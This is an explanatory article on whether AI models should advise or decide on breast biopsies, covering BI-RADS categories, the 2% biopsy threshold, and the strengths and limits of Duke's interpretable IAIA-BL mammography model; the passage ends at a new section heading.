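# Medical AI as decision aid or decision-maker: who should decide on a biopsy

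## How a biopsy is decided and what part a model can play

Artificial intelligence (AI) models for cancer imaging learn from stored scans with known outcomes, then estimate how likely a new scan is to show cancer. A hospital can use such a model as a decision aid, whose output a clinician weighs before deciding, or as a decision-maker, whose output determines what happens to the patient unless someone intervenes. In breast imaging, the difference matters most in the decision whether to do a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a small tissue sample for a pathologist to check for cancer. The alternative is watchful waiting, which means imaging the breast again some months later. Some designers want their models only to advise on that choice. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) say this in *IAIA-BL* about the mammography model they built at Duke University.

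### From mammogram to pathology result

*How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist's Approach?* (Kaplan and Aydemir, 2026) describes a 50-year-old woman with no symptoms. Her screening mammogram, an X-ray of both breasts, shows a 12-millimetre mass with a wavy outline in the upper outer part of the left breast. She has no earlier mammograms on file.

The radiologist who reads a screening mammogram usually does not meet the woman. In much of Europe, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is called double reading. They have the images, her age and perhaps a questionnaire about her family. In this case they lack an earlier mammogram, which would show whether the mass is new or has been there unchanged for a decade. At this step they decide only whether to recall her for more imaging. They cannot yet write "probably benign, look again in six months", because the reporting rules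 allow that assessment only after a full work-up.

At the recall appointment, a specialist chooses the tests. The English patient leaflet *NHS breast screening* lists a physical examination, further mammograms, ultrasound and a biopsy. The radiologist also learns whether the patient can feel a lump, whether it has grown, whether her mother or sister had breast cancer, and what other illnesses she has. None of this is in a mammogram, and it can change the reading. Some aggressive cancers look like fibroadenomas, which are harmless lumps, on ultrasound. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Zhang, Pfob and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that radiologists consider shape alongside age, growth and symptoms.

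Designers can give a model some of these facts too. Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing diagnostic precision for BI‐RADS 4a breast nodules*, gave their model age, family history and BRCA status (whether the woman carries an inherited mutation that raises her risk) along with the ultrasound images, and BRCA status was among the strongest predictors. It is harder to record as data which risks the woman would rather take.

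After the extra imaging, the radiologist assigns a level of suspicion and recommends a biopsy if it is high enough. The woman agrees or declines. In the hospitals where Yang and colleagues worked, a radiologist numbed the breast, guided a needle to the edge of the nodule under live ultrasound and took four to six cores of tissue. Two senior pathologists then decided together whether the tissue was cancerous. Because a needle can miss its target, the team repeated the ultrasound six months after every benign result.

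Most women who are screened for breast cancer are not recalled for further tests. *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023) covers 458,175 US screening examinations from 2011 to 2018, all done with tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that images the breast in thin slices. Radiologists recalled women after 38,203 of these examinations (8.3%) and recommended biopsy after 7,546. The registries recorded 6,490 biopsies, and 2,303 of those women had cancer. For every 1,000 screens, that makes about 83 recalls, 14 biopsies and 5 cancers found by biopsy. There were fewer recorded biopsies than recommendations, which suggests that a radiologist's recommendation does not always decide whether a woman has a biopsy.

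European programmes recall far fewer women than US ones. NHS England's *Record breast screening level* (2025) reports that 68,664 women in England went for further checks in 2023–24 and 16,677 of them had cancer, about one in four. In the US figures it was about one in fourteen. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that German radiologists in the control group, who worked without AI, recalled about 38 women per 1,000, and 14.9% of those recalled had cancer. Part of the contrast arises because England invites women every three years, so more cancers have time to appear between screens. The English programme found 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women in 2024–25, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026), against 5.8 per 1,000 in the US data. A model that cuts recalls in one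 of these systems may have a quite different effect in another.

### BI-RADS and the 2% line

Radiologists record their assessment using BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System of the American College of Radiology (ACR). The categories below follow the ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025).

| Category | Meaning | Likelihood of cancer | What normally follows |
|---|---|---|---|
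| 0 | Incomplete | none given | Recall, or comparison with earlier mammograms |
| 1 | Negative | essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign | essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | above 0%, up to 2% | Imaging again at six months, or continued surveillance |
| 4A | Low suspicion | above 2%, up to 10% | Biopsy |
| 4B | Moderate suspicion | above 10%, up to 50% | Biopsy |
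| 4C | High suspicion | above 50%, below 95% | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Biopsy |
| 6 | Cancer already proven by biopsy | none given | Treatment |

In practice, a risk above about 2% means biopsy. A radiologist normally doesn't measure this risk but assigns a category by judging shape, margin and density, and the terms for describing these features change between editions. Under the 2013 edition, the wavy outline in Kaplan and Aydemir's case counted as a suspicious margin, which most likely put the woman in 4A and sent her to biopsy. The 2025 edition treats the same outline as a feature of shape, only slightly more suspicious than a plain oval, and leaves the final category to a broader reading of the lesion.

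The new edition also "uncouples" assessment from management, so a radiologist may now give a suspicious category and still recommend something other than the usual next step. Kaplan and Aydemir see a legal risk in this. They write that a doctor who gives a suspicious category but recommends a cautious wait should record the reasoning, because that choice is harder to defend afterwards.

Most of the argument about needless biopsies concerns the two categories on either side of the biopsy threshold. Category 3 seems to work well when radiologists use it as intended. AuntMinnie's *6-month follow-up effective for BI-RADS 3 mammo findings* describes a study of 43,628 US women in this category; among the largest group, those with follow-up at six months, 1.5% had cancer. But the radiologist Stamatia Destounis told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that some colleagues would find 20% or 30% of their cases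 in category 3, when it should be a very small part of a practice.

Many benign biopsies are of 4A lesions, which fall above the biopsy threshold. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites one hospital's series of 2,433 biopsies in which 44.5% of the lesions were 4A, and about 8.8% of those were cancer. To spare women biopsies under the present rule, a model would have to identify 4A lesions whose true risk is below 2%. Lowering a lesion's estimated risk from 9% to 5% would not change the decision, because both are above the threshold.

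### What each mistake costs

In Onega and colleagues' data, 64.5% of biopsies were benign, meaning they found no cancer. *Mammographic Screening in Routine Practice* (Conant, 2023) reports a share of about 70%, based on 2.5 million US mammograms.

Needle biopsies are generally safe, though they can cause pain, bleeding and sometimes infection. Open surgical biopsies are riskier. Wang and colleagues report infection in 4–6% of these and haematoma, a pool of blood under the skin, in 2–10%. They also report that 7–12% of women screened annually for ten years will have a benign biopsy, and they put US spending on false-positive mammograms at $2.8 billion a year.

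A subtler harm of false alarms is that some women stop coming for screening. In one analysis that Wang and colleagues cite, 77% of women returned for their next screen after a correct all-clear, compared with 67% after a false alarm that ended in a biopsy recommendation and 61% after one that led to short-interval follow-up. Waiting for follow-up seems to have discouraged women more than being recommended a biopsy.

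Missed cancers are much rarer. Onega and colleagues counted 380 women diagnosed with cancer within a year of a clear screen, against 2,638 whose cancer the screen had caught. Cancers that appear after a clear screen and before the next one is due are called interval cancers, and they are often more aggressive than those found at screening, according to the UCLA-led review covered in Green Prophet's *AI is finding cancer tumors faster* (2026). Some grow so fast that the earlier mammogram showed no trace of them. Others were faintly visible but the reader missed them, and a better reader, human or machine, might catch these.

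### Where the 2% comes from

A threshold for biopsy puts an exchange rate on these two mistakes. Let p be the probability that a finding is cancer, M the harm of missing a cancer and B the harm of a needless biopsy. Waiting has an expected harm of p × M. Biopsy has an expected harm of (1 − p) × B, since a biopsy that finds cancer was no mistake. Biopsy is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × B

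or, rearranged, when p / (1 − p) > B / M. At the threshold itself, call it t, the two harms are equal, and so

M / B = (1 − t) / t

When t is 2%, the ratio is 0.98 / 0.02, or 49. Anyone who sends women to biopsy only when their risk of cancer is at least 2% is treating one missed cancer as being as harmful as 49 needless biopsies.

Other fields weigh a missed cancer against a needless biopsy differently. The paper *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 20%, which means he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as a needless biopsy. A prostate study, *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram*, tested thresholds of 20%, 25% and 30%, which correspond to ratios of 4, 3 and about 2.3.

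A 2% threshold for biopsy means accepting up to 49 benign biopsies for each cancer found, but nobody seems to have chosen that ratio. *What Is the Optimal Threshold at Which to Recommend Breast Biopsy?* (Burnside, Chhatwal and Alagoz, 2012) traces the 2% to a handful of studies of particular mammographic findings that were cancer less than 2% of the time. Follow-up was reasonable for those findings, but the profession then applied the figure to every kind of lesion.

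Burnside and colleagues tested the inherited threshold with a mathematical model of a woman's remaining life. Each year she has some risk of breast cancer, and the radiologist chooses between a biopsy and another mammogram a year later. The researchers estimated yearly changes in risk from 48,744 mammograms at a clinical practice and took survival estimates from national cancer data. They counted each benign biopsy as lost time, rising steadily from two weeks of life at age 40 to four weeks at age 100. They then computed which choice gave the most quality-adjusted life, a measure that gives less weight to time in poor health. Biopsy became the better choice at a risk of 2% for women aged 42 to 75, 1% for younger women, who have more years to lose, and 3–5% for older women.

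This is decent support for the rule. In the model, a benign biopsy at age 50 counts as losing about 2.3 weeks of life. A 2% risk means 49 benign biopsies for each cancer found, which add up to a little over two years. That is roughly what the 2% threshold implies a woman loses if her cancer goes untreated until the next annual mammogram. But the usual alternative to biopsy is another look after six months, which Burnside and colleagues left out. A shorter delay should make a missed cancer less harmful and raise the best threshold.

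The result also depended heavily on how much harm was assigned to the biopsy, and women differ on that. Lars Grimm of Duke University and colleagues surveyed women at five US centres and received 2,747 responses. AuntMinnie's *Women overestimate breast cancer risk, prefer biopsy* reports that the women considered a false-positive biopsy less harmful than six months of anxious follow-up. Taken at face value, that would support a threshold below 2%. However, according to Radiology Business, the same women put the risk of cancer in a category 3 finding at more than 32%, when it is at most 2%. It is hard to know what they would have preferred if they had known the actual risk, and finding that out is part of a doctor's job when talking with a patient.

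### Measuring a reader or a model

The table shows ten invented findings, each with a model's estimate of the risk of cancer and the pathology result.

| Finding | Model's estimate | Pathology |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | cancer |
| B | 45% | benign |
| C | 30% | cancer |
| D | 12% | benign |
| E | 9% | benign |
| F | 6% | cancer |
| G | 4% | benign |
| H | 3% | benign |
| I | 1.5% | benign |
| J | 1% | benign |

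If the clinic biopsies everything above 2%, it biopsies A to H. Sensitivity, the share of cancers called suspicious, is then three of three, or 100%. Specificity, the share of non-cancers called clear, is two of seven, or 29%. Positive predictive value, the share of suspicious calls that turn out to be cancer, is three of eight, or 38%, which is close to the real US figure for biopsies.

If the threshold is raised to 10%, only A to D go to biopsy. Specificity rises to 71% and positive predictive value to 50%, but sensitivity falls to 67% because F, who had cancer, is no longer biopsied. The clinic spares three women a needless biopsy but misses one cancer. At 49 to 1, the harm of the missed cancer far outweighs the benefit of the three avoided biopsies.

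AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the model ranks cases and does not depend on where the line is. It is the chance that the model scores a random cancer above a random non-cancer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Three cancers and seven benign findings make 21 pairs. A scores higher than all seven benign findings, C higher than six and F higher than four, so the AUC is 17/21, or 0.81. It is the same at the 2% line and the 10% line, although the two lines have very different consequences for patients.

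Net benefit accounts for the consequences of each decision. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains the method, which adds one for each cancer found and subtracts a weight for each false alarm. The threshold sets that weight, here 1/49. For these ten women, the model scores 3 − 5/49, or 2.90, with the line at 2%, and 1.96 with the line at 10%. Taking a biopsy from all ten without a model scores 2.86. A missed cancer carries so much weight here that even a useful model can score only slightly higher than taking a biopsy from everyone.

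The same trade-off appears in real lesions. In *Combined morphology and distribution features for risk stratification*, a study of calcium specks that doctors had already biopsied, raising the threshold from 4A to 4B increased specificity from 48.0% to 81.1% but lowered sensitivity from 96.3% to 89.0%. If those rates held across US biopsies, where benign results outnumber cancers by about 1.8 to 1, the higher threshold would avoid roughly eight benign biopsies for each additional cancer missed, far fewer than 49. This estimate is only a rough guide because the study covers a selected group at one institution.

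Published accuracy figures also apply to a particular step. Onega and colleagues report a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 92.2% for the initial reading of the screening mammogram. In the same data, the positive predictive value is 6.9% for a recall, 32.2% for a biopsy recommendation and 35.5% for a biopsy that was done.

### How much a model can decide

In its least powerful role, a model marks an area on the mammogram and the radiologist decides whether it is significant. A model can go further and estimate the probability that a lesion is cancer, which the radiologist weighs with everything else. Zhang and colleagues consider using a model this way, as a second reader or a structured prompt, the safest option for breast ultrasound.

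A model can also set the order in which mammograms are read. HealthDay's *AI Risk Stratification Can ID High-Risk Women From Screening Mammograms* (2026) describes a project at a public hospital led by Maggie Chung of the University of California, San Francisco. A model called Mirai scored mammograms as they came in and flagged 525 of 4,145 as high-risk. Staff offered those women a reading and any further imaging the same day, though doctors still made every diagnosis. Among the 100 who accepted, those who needed a biopsy waited 87.2% less time for it than comparable patients.

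A model given more power determines how many people read a mammogram. Where two radiologists normally read each one, the model can send low-risk mammograms to a single reader. A large Swedish trial tested this arrangement.

The next option is to cancel biopsies by rule. If a radiologist rates a lesion 4A and the model's score falls below a set value, the woman gets follow-up imaging instead of a biopsy. Zhang and colleagues would first want prospective testing, a stated target for sensitivity, a local audit of missed cancers and explicit rules for when a doctor's concern overrides the score. Small studies cannot meet that standard. Yang and colleagues' model caught all 18 cancers in its test set, but with so few cases, the confidence interval for its sensitivity extends down to 81.5%. A fifth of their 4A nodules were also malignant, twice the upper limit for that category, so the women in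 the study may not resemble those in an ordinary clinic.

At its most autonomous, a model decides alone. The Institut national du cancer, France's cancer agency, describes a trial of 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain, in which software classed some mammograms as low-risk. These counted as normal with no radiologist involved, while standard double reading of the same women ran in parallel. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that the AI-supported strategy found over 15% more cancers and that recalls rose by about 14%.

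Software that circles an area on an image is a decision aid, and software that issues an all-clear on an image no radiologist has read is a decision-maker. Cases in between are harder to label, and a model can go from aid to decision-maker without any change to its code. Its estimate of the probability of cancer is advice as long as the radiologist is free to weigh it. But if the hospital adds a rule that anything under 2% goes to follow-up instead of biopsy, the difference between 1.9% and 2.1% decides whether a woman has a biopsy, and the model has in effect made the choice.

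Hospitals often respond to this worry by requiring a person to approve each decision before it takes effect, an arrangement called a human in the loop. This formally keeps every model an aid. But suppose two radiologists each approve all 100 of a model's proposals. One studies every image, forms a view and finds that the model's proposal matches it, while the other only glances at the score before signing. Their records are identical, even though the model is the decision-maker for the second radiologist's patients.

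We can tell these two apart only by looking at the cases the model gets wrong, and some of those errors take a long time to surface. When the model wrongly recommends a biopsy and the doctor signs off, pathology reveals the error soon afterwards. When it wrongly recommends against one, there is no tissue to test, and the error may stay hidden until the follow-up scan or until the woman finds a lump herself.

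## Why one team built an aid: the Duke mammography model

Duke researchers were working on computer aids for the biopsy decision long before IAIA-BL. In *Computer aid for decision to biopsy breast masses on mammography*, Bilska-Wolak, Floyd and colleagues (2005) tested a program that used a person's description of the mass instead of the image. The description consisted of 16 items from the BI-RADS vocabulary and the patient's history. The program returned a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common that description is among cancers than among benign masses. The researchers developed it on 670 masses and chose a cut-off that missed none of the cancers among them. On 151 new masses, all 43 cancers scored above the cut-off, while 26% of the benign masses (about 28) scored below it and might have avoided biopsy. With only 43 cancers, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity extends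 down to about 92%.

IAIA-BL, short for Interpretable AI Algorithm for Breast Lesions, came out 16 years later. Joseph Lo, a professor of radiology, worked on both models. The newer one takes the mammogram itself as input, and its designers cared most about showing how it reaches its answer. Barnett and colleagues call their models "decision aids, rather than decision makers".

IAIA-BL is an interpretable model, meaning that the reasons it displays are the computation it performs. The more common approach is to train a black box, a network whose workings people cannot follow, and explain it afterwards, for example with a saliency map that highlights the pixels that seem to have affected the output. Barnett and colleagues avoid these maps because they tend to highlight edges and don't show what the network did with the highlighted pixels. In Pratt School of Engineering's *The First AI Breast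 Cancer Sleuth That Shows Its Work* (2022), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist on the team, compares the options to house appraisers. A black box is like an appraiser who gives only a price, and a saliency map is like one who adds that the roof and the backyard mattered. IAIA-BL is closer to an appraiser who points to nearby houses with the same copper roof and pool and says how much these features added to the price.

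### From image to probability

A radiologist first marks the mass, because IAIA-BL does not search for lesions. Software crops the marked area with some surrounding tissue and scales it to 224 × 224 pixels. The image then goes through the early layers of VGG-16, a standard image-recognition network already trained on everyday photographs. These layers turn the image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, each a list of 512 numbers that describes one part of the image.

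The model compares every patch with 11 prototypes. Each prototype is also a list of 512 numbers, copied during training from a patch of a Duke mammogram, so the software can display that patch beside the new image. Four prototypes represent circumscribed margins, which are sharp edges that usually mean a benign mass. Three represent indistinct margins, which are blurred. The other four represent spiculated margins, where thin lines radiate from the mass, a common sign of invasive cancer.

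Let d be the squared distance between a patch and a prototype, found by squaring the difference at each of the 512 positions and adding up the results. The similarity is

s = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2. A distance of 0.1 scores 2.4, a distance of 1 scores 0.7 and a distance of 10 scores 0.1, so only close matches count for much.

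Each prototype now has 196 similarities, which the software can lay over the mammogram as a heat map. The model averages the nine highest, roughly the top 5%, to get one number per prototype. The team adapted this design from ProtoPNet, an earlier network that worked well on photographs of birds and used only the highest similarity. Averaging suits mammograms better because a margin runs all the way around a mass, and it also improved accuracy.

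A layer of weights then combines the 11 averages into three scores, one for each margin type. Each weight starts at +1 if the prototype belongs to that type and −1 if it doesn't, and training adjusts it from there. The last step is a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability:

m = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

probability of cancer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(m − 155)/100))

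The team fitted this step only after the margin classifier was complete, so that data on which masses were cancer could not bias how the model classified margins. The formula uses only the three margin scores.

Barnett and colleagues show a lesion with a sharp left edge and a blurred right edge. The left edge matches circumscribed prototypes, the right edge matches an indistinct one, and the model correctly classifies the mass as indistinct. The table works through a similar example, using invented similarity scores and the starting weights.

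| Margin type | Total similarity to its prototypes | Margin score | Probability of this margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumscribed | 8 | 8 − 9 − 5 = −6 | 12% |
| Indistinct | 9 | 9 − 8 − 5 = −4 | 88% |
| Spiculated | 5 | 5 − 8 − 9 = −12 | under 1% |

Here m is 96 + 40 − 72, or 64, and the probability of cancer is 29%. The radiologist can see the blurred edge next to the old lesion the model matched it to and judge whether they are alike.

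The formula is also short enough to check by hand. With the starting weights, a blurred edge counts neither for nor against cancer, although the Pratt School of Engineering lists fuzzy edges among the best predictors of cancer. The indistinct-margin score has a weight of −10, but resembling an indistinct prototype also lowers the other two margin scores. One extra point of similarity therefore changes m by −10, +16 and −6 through the three scores, which adds up to zero. One extra point of similarity to a circumscribed prototype lowers m by 12, and one to a spiculated prototype raises it by 32. The trained weights will differ, but anyone who has them can repeat the sum, which is impossible with a black box.

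### Penalising the wrong part of the image

The team first used ProtoPNet unchanged. It classified margins accurately, but some of its prototypes for spiculated margins showed healthy tissue, which meant the network was identifying spiculated masses by something other than their spicules.

To correct this, the radiologist Fides Schwartz traced the informative part of the margin on 30 images. Each tracing becomes a mask, with 0 inside the traced area and 1 everywhere else. During training, the computer multiplies each prototype's heat map by the mask, pixel by pixel. This removes any activation (high similarity) inside the traced area and leaves the activation outside it. The penalty for one image is

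Σ ‖mask × heat map‖ over prototypes of the correct margin type

+ Σ ‖heat map‖ over prototypes of the other types

where the double bars measure the overall size of a map. The second sum has no mask because a spiculated prototype should not match any part of a smooth mass. For images without a tracing, the penalty covers activation outside the area marked as the lesion.

Training minimises this tracing penalty together with three other terms. The largest penalises predicting the wrong margin type. The other two pull an image's patches towards prototypes of its own type and push them away from the rest. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning*, give the tracing penalty a weight of only 0.001. They found that the heat maps matched the radiologist's markings less well without the penalty, and that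 doubling its weight made the classifier less accurate.

### Results at Duke

The team collected 1,136 images of masses from 484 patients. It then excluded more than half of them, 579 with obscured margins and 41 with microlobulated (finely scalloped) ones. Of the 516 images left, 78 formed the test set.

Ou, Barnett and colleagues report in *A User Interface to Communicate Interpretable AI Decisions to Radiologists* that all these patients had already had a biopsy. Every mass could therefore be checked against pathology, but the data include no masses that radiologists had judged safe to watch, even though the model is supposed to help choose between biopsy and watching.

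IAIA-BL reached an AUC of 0.95 for classifying margins, the same as an ordinary VGG-16 network. Its AUC for predicting cancer was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for VGG-16 and 0.91 for Duke radiologists who estimated the risk from the images. The radiologists had more information than the model, but they used consumer-grade monitors and do not normally estimate risk as a percentage. The confidence intervals overlap, so the model may not be worse than the radiologists, but nothing suggests it is better.

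The team also measured activation precision, which is the share of the most strongly activated pixels that fall inside an area the radiologist marked. It was 94% for the whole lesion, compared with about half for ProtoPNet, but only 41% for the traced part of the margin. Most of the strongest activation was therefore in the mass but outside the part that Schwartz considered informative.

### The designers' argument and the 2% line

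Barnett and colleagues argue that a prediction of "malignant" with no explanation is no use to a radiologist, because doctors already biopsy everything above a 2% risk. A black box may also base its prediction on something irrelevant, such as the equipment that took the image. A model that explains its predictions in BI-RADS terms fits the way radiologists already work, and a radiologist who sees a bad reason can overrule it.

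These reasons for making a model interpretable don't settle who should decide. A hospital could let an interpretable model decide, or treat a black box's output as advice. The stronger reasons for leaving the decision to the radiologist are that IAIA-BL was no more accurate than the Duke radiologists and doesn't have the woman's age or history.

The point about the 2% line applies only to scores above 2%. If the model were well calibrated, meaning that about 1 in 100 masses scored at 1% are cancer, a doctor could use a score of 1% to change a biopsy recommendation to follow-up without any explanation. The 2005 aid relied on the same idea, using a cut-off and showing no reasoning.

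Calibration is difficult to show at such low risks. To be 95% confident that a group of masses has a risk below 2%, researchers would need about 150 of them without a single cancer, and IAIA-BL's whole test set had 78 images. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reports that 6 of the 30 Duke images with scores below 3% showed cancer.

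That 20% is partly due to the test set, in which 36 of the 78 images showed cancer. In the same data, cancers scored below 3% about 17% of the time and benign masses about 57%, so as a rough estimate, a low score divides the odds of cancer by 3.4. For a 4A mass with a risk of 8.8%, the share of cancers in the hospital series described earlier, the risk would fall to 2.7%, which still means biopsy. This estimate is optimistic because the radiologist has normally already considered the margin when choosing 4A.

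The designers overstate their case when they say a model needs explanations to change how patients are managed, but explanations would make a score easier to combine with other evidence. A radiologist who knows that the score comes only from the margin can avoid counting the margin twice and can add information the model didn't have. Without an explanation, it is hard to know what the score already takes into account.

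### Confounders

A model is confounded when it relies on something that merely accompanies the disease in its training data. The Pratt School of Engineering describes a model that learned to recognise equipment from a cancer ward and rated lesions as more likely to be cancer when the images came from that equipment. *Label leakage through file headers* (Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi, 2026) describes a similar flaw in a hip-fracture model. The scanner could be identified from the X-rays alone, with an AUC of 1.00. When researchers balanced the test set for patient and hospital factors, the model predicted fractures no better than chance.

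Toufah and colleagues found the same danger in public mammography collections. In a collection from King Abdulaziz University, the image file's dimensions alone separated suspicious from normal breasts, with an AUC of 1.00 in one copy of the data and 0.98 in another. In part of a Chinese collection, the serial number in the patient's identifier predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.99. A network trained on such data could score very well by relying on these cues, without learning anything about breasts.

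Standard processing does not remove the problem. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) processed three collections identically, and a model could still identify which one an image came from almost perfectly (AUC 0.9998). When they added abnormal cases from two of the collections to the training data for a Canadian screening programme, AUC on Canadian images fell from 0.74 to 0.62.

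The designers were therefore right to worry about confounding, but interpretability alone does not prevent it. The unmodified ProtoPNet was interpretable but still relied on healthy tissue. Its display revealed the fault, and Schwartz's tracings were needed to correct it. Researchers can also find confounders without an explanation from the model, for example by testing whether file dimensions predict the diagnosis.

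The evidence that VGG-16 relied on confounders is also fairly weak. Barnett and colleagues say that VGG-16 and ProtoPNet should not be used in practice because their activation extends outside the lesion. But for VGG-16 they measured this with GradCAM and GradCAM++, which produce the kind of after-the-fact map they call unreliable. A better test is to compare how much accuracy all three models lose at other hospitals.

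### The right place but the wrong answer

Moffett and colleagues ran this test on images from two sources: Emory University (58 women) and iCAD, a company that sells mammography software (207 women). They had retrained VGG-16 to fix a bug, so its Duke results differ slightly from the 2021 results.

| | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin AUC, Duke | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Margin AUC, Emory | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
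| Margin AUC, iCAD (spiculated or not) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Activation inside the lesion box, Duke | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Activation inside the lesion box, Emory | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Activation inside the lesion box, iCAD | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Cancer AUC, Duke | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Cancer AUC, Emory | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

The activation figures for VGG-16 come from GradCAM++. The table has no cancer AUC for iCAD because all but two of the 449 iCAD masses were cancer. In one place, the paper gives IAIA-BL's cancer AUC at Emory as 0.84, with the same confidence interval as at Duke. This looks like a copying error.

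IAIA-BL's activation stayed on the lesion, but its margin classifications became much less accurate. Its AUC on indistinct margins at Emory was 0.50, no better than guessing. VGG-16 lost slightly less accuracy than IAIA-BL, which would be surprising if it had depended heavily on the background. ProtoPNet's cancer AUC fell the most, as expected of a confounded model, though the confidence intervals at the two hospitals overlap for every model.

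IAIA-BL failed partly because a heat map shows where a patch resembles a prototype but not what makes them alike. The 512 numbers may reflect how sharp the edge is, but also contrast or grain, which vary between machines. About 80% of the Duke test images came from GE machines, while every Emory image came from a Hologic machine and went through proprietary processing. A mask can exclude a confounder in the background, but not one that affects the whole image, including the lesion. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that networks can use cues people cannot see, so a radiologist may also find such a confounder hard to notice.

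Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether networks give better answers when they use the right part of an image. They trained networks with several methods that discourage the use of anything outside a marked area. They began with artificial images containing one or two crosses, where a small box in one corner indicated the answer. In the test images, the box was in the opposite corner. An ordinary network relied on the box and got every test image wrong. The methods moved the heat maps away from the box, and accuracy improved. In medical images, the methods also helped when the test data differed from the training data. But how well a heat map matched the expert's markings was not strongly linked to how well the network did on new images.

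The margin labels were also made differently at the two hospitals. One radiologist labelled them all at Duke, while several did so at Emory during routine work. Radiologists often disagree about margins, so some of the fall from 0.95 to 0.63 may reflect different labelling habits. Pathology is a more reliable standard, and against it IAIA-BL's AUC fell less, from 0.84 to 0.74. Emory's patients were also younger, and the model had been trained on only a few hundred images, so Emory's images probably included kinds of mass that were missing from the training set.

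The activation figures may also overstate the model's performance. Emory's radiologists seem to have drawn looser boxes around the lesions, and a larger box captures more activation even if some of it falls on healthy tissue. The measure also doesn't account for whether the activation is on the margin, the only feature the model is meant to classify.

### Reasons in BI-RADS terms

Since margin type is a BI-RADS feature, a radiologist can compare the model's finding with the one in the report. But IAIA-BL recognises only three of the five margin types, and it does not handle calcium specks, the other main type of breast lesion. The categories are also somewhat subjective. Barnett and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists' agreement on margins ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's agreement with its Duke annotator was higher, at 0.74, but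 that comparison favours the model because it was trained on the same radiologist's labels.

The explanations are also less specific than the terms suggest. In *FPN-IAIA-BL*, a later paper from the same group, Yang, Kishore and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the original model often highlighted the entire lesion, so the user still had to analyse the margin. Their new version highlights finer details, but its margin AUC is 0.88, compared with 0.95 for the original. They attribute the drop to a larger network that is harder to train.

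Limiting a model to familiar terms also keeps it from using any feature radiologists have no word for. Schwartz told Pratt School of Engineering that a computer may occasionally find something people can't, but probably not in most cases, and that it is better to understand what information the computer used. In the Duke test, the model limited to margins scored 0.84 for cancer and the unrestricted VGG-16 scored 0.87. With 75 images, that difference is too small to show whether the restriction lowers performance.

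### Overruling the model

The designers expect a radiologist to dismiss a prediction when the reasoning behind it is wrong. Barnett and colleagues give an example in which the model calls a spiculated mass circumscribed. The heat map covers the smooth edge at the top and misses the spicules at the bottom. A radiologist who has noticed the spicules can see why the model is wrong, but didn't need its help. The explanation may convince a radiologist who has overlooked them, because it shows a smooth edge matched with another smooth edge.

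The Pratt School of Engineering says that people working with the model will be able to recognise its mistakes, but the team has so far tested this only on a very small scale. Ou and colleagues built a screen that shows the mammogram, the predicted margin, the model's confidence and, on request, the two most similar old cases. Full heat maps were too detailed to take in quickly, and simple boxes included too much of the lesion. The team chose a semi-transparent overlay that highlights the top 5% of pixels, and replaced the raw similarity scores with "high", "medium" and "low".

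A radiologist, a medical physics professor and a computer science graduate student then assessed 75 patients' images with and without the model's output. Their initials match those of Schwartz, Lo and Alina Barnett, three of IAIA-BL's designers. All three became more confident when the model was right. The student's cancer estimates improved whether the model was right or wrong, while the physicist's got worse when it was wrong. The radiologist's estimates did not change.

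According to the paper's abstract, the model increases readers' confidence and accuracy. That is a generous summary, because the only radiologist among the readers became no more accurate. The results section is more careful and describes the trial as too small for general conclusions. The three readers had also designed the model, so the trial shows little about how a radiologist who had never seen it would react to its errors.

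The trial was more useful for finding faults in the model. The readers noticed that it sometimes highlighted the whole lesion, and that it gave low similarity scores to cases that looked very alike. Sometimes both comparison cases came from the same mammogram. *A User Interface to Communicate Interpretable AI Decisions to Radiologists*, a poster by Mitra, Barnett and Rudin, describes how they fixed this last problem by replacing the duplicate on the display with the nearest other prototype. The radiologist then gets two distinct cases to compare, but one of them replaces a case the model had ranked among its closest matches. The display therefore no longer shows exactly what the model computed, and showing the actual computation was the main advantage over after-the-fact explanations.

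The team won funding for a proper reader study, according to Pratt School of Engineering's 2022 article, and Mitra and colleagues planned one with more radiologists and trainees. The team does not appear to have published results as of December 2026, so there is still no good evidence that radiologists make better biopsy decisions with IAIA-BL than without it.

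## Theory: when a radiologist with a model should beat either alone

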